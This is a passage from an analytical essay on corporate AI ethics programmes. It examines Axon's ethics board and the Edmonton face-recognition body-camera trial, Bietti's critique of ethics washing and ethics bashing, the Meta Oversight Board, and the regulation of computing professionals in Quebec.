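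The board itself lasted half as long. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), or eight according to an Associated Press story that Sentinel Colorado carried in December 2025. Axon paused the drone project within days, so the members influenced the plan more by resigning publicly than they had by staying. Later that year Axon set up a successor, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products, according to Schuett and colleagues.

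On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first force in the world to test Axon body cameras with face recognition, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Up to 50 officers took part. The software compared faces with a list of 6,341 people the police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and with a second list of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. The trial was to run in daylight until the end of the month. Officers received no alerts, and staff examined the matches later at the station.

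Smith called the trial "early-stage field research," not a product launch. Axon said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019 but acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the old board, asked Axon to publish its evaluations and said he wanted more evidence of improvement. He objected to this pilot's lack of transparency and accountability, not to a pilot as such: "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead."

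Friedman could say this only as a private citizen. Most company ethics boards can't compel anyone either, though Schuett and colleagues describe Meta's Oversight Board as an exception, because its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram bind the company. Axon had not promised to be bound by its board's decisions. The board did reasonably well on outside involvement, one of Wagner's six criteria, but Axon still stopped following its advice once the company had changed its mind.

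The case fits poorly with Segerdahl's view that the failure to notice is the greater problem. The members of Axon's board noticed the trouble with face recognition in 2019 and with armed drones in 2022, but they had no power to enforce their judgement.

Closer attention might have helped in one respect. An objection based on reliability weakens as the technology improves, and Smith now claims that it has improved. The legal scholar Gideon Christian objected to the Edmonton trial on different grounds, as Biometric Update reported. He wrote that the public had accepted body cameras as a way to watch the police, and that the police were now using them to watch the public. Alberta's government had made the cameras compulsory in 2023 in the name of transparency. Greater accuracy would not answer Christian's objection, which depends on knowing the cameras' purpose in that place, the kind of knowledge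 Rességuier and Rodrigues want ethicists to look for.

Privacy law applied in Edmonton, but it didn't quickly settle the dispute over the police trial of facial recognition on body cameras. The police sent Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, their assessment of the privacy risks on 2 December, the day they announced the trial and the day before it began. According to a CBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*, the police said they didn't legally need her response at the trial stage, and she said they did. In the European Union, the police would have faced a ban on real-time face recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says its own ethical principles have kept it from using the technology to identify people proactively on body cameras,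 but it hasn't ruled out doing so later.

On 24 October 2026 Axon (2026) announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announcement does not list face recognition as a feature, though the company says the extra power will also support future AI tools. Axon credits its advisory council with helping it develop new technologies responsibly, but it gives no example of a product that the council changed or stopped.

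## Bietti's case against both ethics washing and ethics bashing

In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti concludes that many in-house ethics programmes are a façade and that moral philosophy confirms much of what their critics say. Her article is not a defence of corporate ethics, although its title, which pairs ethics washing with "ethics bashing", can give that impression. But she rejects some critics' further conclusion that ethics is worthless because companies misuse it. Companies also misuse statistics, and people don't give up statistics for that reason.

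Bietti uses the example of surveillance to show what people would lose by giving up moral argument. Many find surveillance "creepy", but a legislator can't work out from that feeling what to do about it. Someone who thinks being watched makes people censor themselves, and so stunts their development, might still accept data collection that helps people find good work. Someone who worries about harm would look for ways to reduce discrimination. Someone who thinks covert watching is disrespectful in itself might want to ban it. Even a legislator who never asks which objection is strongest will write a bill that favours one of them.

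### Ethics against law

Bietti finds three fallacies in ethics bashing: opposing ethics to law, equating ethics with self-interested politics, and opposing ethics to justice. In the abstract of the 2020 version, she complained that critics set philosophy against political representation and social organising. In 2021 she added law to the start of that list.

On this point, Bietti criticizes Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official who led the work on the General Data Protection Regulation. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), Nemitz asked which AI challenges society can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable rules made by a democratic process. Bietti replies that the question assumes legal positivism, the view that what the law is does not depend on whether it is morally good. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin,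 she argues that legal work always involves ethics, because people express moral and political commitments whenever they write, interpret or apply law.

This is unfair to legal positivists, who hold that a rule becomes valid law through its source, such as a vote in parliament, and that a bad rule can be as valid as a good one. They can still agree that legislators put their moral views into statutes. H. L. A. Hart, whom Bietti cites for the positivist position, accepted that morality influences law.

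Her objection also does not refute Nemitz's practical point about enforcement, which Wagner made too. Dworkin would agree with them, since his theory is about how judges should interpret the law and gives no legal force to a company's code. Nemitz doesn't treat law as value-free either. He praises it for letting judges interpret it, and he wants legislators to test every law against fundamental rights.

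Nemitz calls ethics "a good thing", welcomes company ethics that goes beyond legal duties, and says that ethical rules can be precursors of law. His only objection is that they cannot replace law, because they lack democratic legitimacy and nobody can enforce them. He decides what needs a statute by the "principle of essentiality", under which parliament must legislate on anything that concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state. In 2023 he was still saying that society cannot leave AI to self-regulation and ethics "alone", according to Boston Global Forum's *The Human Imperative* (2023).

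Bietti is right that Nemitz needs moral argument to apply his principle. For example, Nemitz defends a law requiring machines to identify themselves in political debate by arguing that citizens in a democracy need to know whether they are arguing with a person. This is a good moral argument. (The EU's AI Act now contains a broader duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.) But Nemitz could accept Bietti's point without changing his conclusion.

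Salomé Viljoen, writing in the same special issue as Bietti, has a better objection to relying on law. She argues that industry can capture law as well as ethics, and that law helped create the problems. Nemitz partly concedes the first point, noting that dominant companies may be best placed to influence a statute and may welcome one that restrains their competitors. Public enforcement also depends on who holds office. Bietti expected the nomination of Alvaro Bedoya, a critic of face recognition, to the Federal Trade Commission to mark a turning point. In December 2023 the commission did bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, but in March 2025 President Trump dismissed Bedoya.

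### Ethics against politics and justice

The other two fallacies come from reducing ethics to what companies do. In the first, a critic sees a company steer its ethics board and concludes that moral argument is just politics. In the second, a critic decides that "ethics" covers only small matters, such as correcting a biased program, and that people who care about inequality should talk about "justice" instead. Bietti reports that this contrast became a central topic at a 2019 conference on fairness in computing. She answers that any adequate ethics has to include structural inequality, and that critics who call a company's conduct unjust are already doing ethics.

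The answer is correct, but the dispute is partly about a word. Bietti uses "ethics" to mean the moral rhetoric of technology circles and "moral philosophy" to mean the discipline. A critic who adopts the same usage and dismisses "ethics" has dismissed only the rhetoric, which Bietti also wants to dismiss. To show that someone is guilty of ethics bashing, she has to show that they reject moral reasoning itself, and her examples seldom do. In one, the human rights expert Philip Alston joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Even Munn, who later called AI ethics useless, attacked lists of principles and recommended other work on moral grounds.

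### Does ethics work inside a company do any good?

Bietti makes three arguments against corporate ethics. First, it does little good for society, which she calls a lack of instrumental value. Second, it lacks much of the intrinsic value of moral inquiry, because it may not question the employer's business. Third, it does epistemic harm by narrowing what the public thinks possible. She allows for exceptions and accepts self-regulation where a public agency would be ineffective and the company's own rules would bring real improvements.

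Her evidence for the first argument is mostly about control. Apple had barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances since he joined, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. Google fired Timnit Gebru in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell soon afterwards. (Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its security rules.)

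The firings show that a company can punish its ethicists, and others in the same job will have noticed. Apple's and Microsoft's secrecy is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether an ethicist's hidden work is useless or merely confidential. Bietti herself observes that the public reaction to the firings may have done some good. The paper appeared in 2021 and became widely known, partly because of the dispute. Gebru and Mitchell, like the Axon board members who resigned, exerted some of their influence by leaving.

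Bietti's best example is IBM's announcement in June 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon and Microsoft soon announced limits of their own. Bietti attributes IBM's decision to the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, not to the company's internal ethics process. The timing supports her, but IBM's ethics staff may have argued for withdrawal for years and won only when the protests made it attractive to management. IBM's internal records from before June 2020 could settle the matter, but they aren't public.

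At one point Bietti goes further and writes that the primary function of ethics work inside a company "cannot be to benefit society at large". If that is true by definition, no evidence could count against it, and it doesn't show that society fails to benefit. Work done inside a company can benefit society. Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt in 1959 as an employee of Volvo, which then let its competitors use the patent. The law was still important, and Nemitz says that the legal duty to wear seat belts, which industry and motoring clubs fought, eventually halved traffic deaths.

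The more modest claim, that ethics programmes usually achieve little, can be tested. It would be doubtful if researchers found many cases in which ethics staff stopped or changed a profitable product before outsiders complained. Axon's 2019 decision to keep face recognition off its body cameras comes close, though campaigners were already pressing the industry. A few such cases wouldn't be enough, since companies have good reason to publicise their successes and keep quiet about the advice they ignored.

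### May an ethicist question the business?

Bietti's second argument is that moral inquiry is valuable for its own sake when people pursue it out of commitment to truth or justice, and loses some of that value when they do it to please an employer. She bases this argument on what company ethicists may ask rather than on their motives, since many of them are sincere. An in-house philosopher who finds that a face recognition program makes more errors on Black people may recommend correcting it. But if the philosopher may not also ask whether the police should have the program at all, the company's interests are limiting the inquiry.

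This argument would be weaker if ethicists had a written mandate to question the business and there were examples of them using it without losing their jobs. Even without such a mandate, a restricted inquiry can have some value. Hospital ethics committees, for example, give worthwhile advice on particular patients without reconsidering how the country should pay for healthcare. Bietti partly concedes this by saying that restricted inquiry does not reach its "full potential".

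Bietti also claims that ethics becomes less valuable to society the more people do it for outside rewards. This is harder to believe, since a surgeon who operates only for the money may save as many lives as one who loves the work. The limits on an ethicist's questions matter to the public mainly because they leave harmful products unexamined, so the argument again depends on whether the work does any good.

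### The Facebook Oversight Board

The third argument applies even to ethics programmes that do some good. People who see a company dealing with a problem may stop looking for other solutions, and may come to accept products they used to oppose. Bietti's main example is the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Facebook (now Meta) set up to rule on whether particular posts should stay online. She grants that the board may bring needed transparency, but thinks it will shield Facebook from courts and legislators and draw attention to individual posts and away from the News Feed, the program that decides which posts people see and therefore how far misinformation spreads.

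Later events in Europe count against the first of these predictions and against a strong version of the second. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, two years after the Board began taking cases. The law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their recommendation systems create, so the legislators looked beyond individual posts. The United States has passed no comparable federal law, but the First Amendment's protection of speech made one unlikely with or without the Board.

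Bietti's claims about the Board's limits are better supported. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Board complained in April that Meta had made the changes hastily. The Board can bind Meta only on particular posts, so it could not stop a policy change that affected millions of them.

None of this measures what the public thinks possible. The environmental experiment by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, in which voluntary programmes reduced people's wish for stricter regulation, comes closest. A researcher could test Bietti's claim directly by describing the Oversight Board to one of two groups and asking both what they would do about misinformation. If the group that read about the Board proposed just as many laws and changes to the News Feed as the other group, that would be evidence against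 her claim.

Bietti proposes that reform start mainly outside companies. She wants the philosophers and boards who assess technology to have a mandate that reaches beyond the company, and not to depend mainly on its money. She doesn't say who would pay them instead, or how outsiders would get access to unreleased products. Such access is the main advantage of in-house ethicists.

### Who gets to define ethics?

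Ben Green, who edited the special issue, agrees with Bietti that the misuse of ethics is no reason to give it up, but he is more interested in power than in the nature of moral reasoning. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), he argues that everyone wants to be ethical, and that the dispute is over what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it. On this view, the Google employees who objected to the membership of the 2019 council were right to focus on it, because the members would have helped decide what counted as an ethical question. Green's approach is weaker at explaining who deserved to win the argument than at explaining who won. To say that a company's definition is worse than its critics', he needs the kind of moral reasoning that Bietti defends.

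In another article in the issue, Green recommends that data scientists openly embrace politics instead of ethics. The philosopher Raymond Geuss offers a starting point in *Philosophy and Real Politics* (2008), where he advises asking who does what to whom, and for whose benefit, before setting out any principles. Some evidence suggests that starting from cases helps. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who worked on an American commission on medical research in the 1970s, recalled that its members usually agreed on what to do in particular cases and began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their answers.

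Relabelling ethics as politics might also bring in people who have not studied moral philosophy, but public relations departments would probably soon adopt the new label too. Whatever its merits, OpenAI's 2023 grant programme "Democratic inputs to AI" shows that companies can also use political language.

Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, worries about the critics' opinion of themselves. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026), he coins "us-washing" to mean blaming AI in order to whitewash ourselves. He recalls a note taped to a cash register at a railway station, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who had already reduced a human smile to a tool for customer satisfaction should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that offer condolences. He also holds consumers responsible, since they want the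 product.

This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks a better-behaved industry would solve everything. But "we" covers people with very different amounts of power. The cashier didn't write the note, and someone the police stop because of a faulty face match never chose to be a customer. If everyone is responsible, it becomes harder to make specific demands of the company that sold the software.

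### Lessons from medicine and Quebec

Delacroix and Wagner want to give ethics a place in law that companies don't control, and their model is British healthcare. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, even if most doctors would have acted differently. Professional ethics therefore helps determine what the law requires. Some lawyers complained that the courts had handed their responsibility to the profession, and judges no longer apply the test to what doctors must tell patients about risks.

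The profession also changed its own rules. Until 1995 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, mainly told them what misconduct could end their registration. It then began to set out what good practice requires. Delacroix and Wagner also point to the lay members who sit on the tribunals that review the detention of psychiatric patients. They want professional bodies in computing to develop standards in a similar way, with public participation and penalties for members who break them. They found that the Association for Computing Machinery called violations of its code "inconsistent with membership" but left it unclear whether it would expel anyone.

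Expulsion would matter less in computing than in medicine. A doctor who loses registration can't practise in Britain, but a programmer who leaves the association can keep working. The medical model depends on a state-backed licence, which is why Delacroix and Wagner took an interest in Quebec's Bill 29. By their account, the 2019 proposal would have extended engineers' licensing requirements to some autonomous computer systems and their software. They liked the idea but thought the wording could cover almost any computing system, so they suggested starting with a few high-risk uses, such as tools for political campaigns.

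A coalition including Microsoft and the Montreal company Element AI lobbied against the licence and proposed certification for "critical software" instead. The legislature passed the bill on 24 September 2020, before Delacroix and Wagner's article appeared. *An Act to amend the Professional Code and other provisions* (2020), as published in the Gazette officielle du Québec, reserves work on structures such as bridges and dams, and on certain building and energy systems, for engineers, but omits the clause on computer systems. The government can add other kinds of work by regulation, but the Act also provides that nothing in it prevents a person from "engaging in his information technology activities".

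The coalition got the outcome it wanted, though the text doesn't show why legislators dropped the clause. Delacroix and Wagner's own criticism suggests that legislators had a respectable reason to narrow it, but dropping it also exempted the high-risk systems that Delacroix and Wagner would have licensed first.
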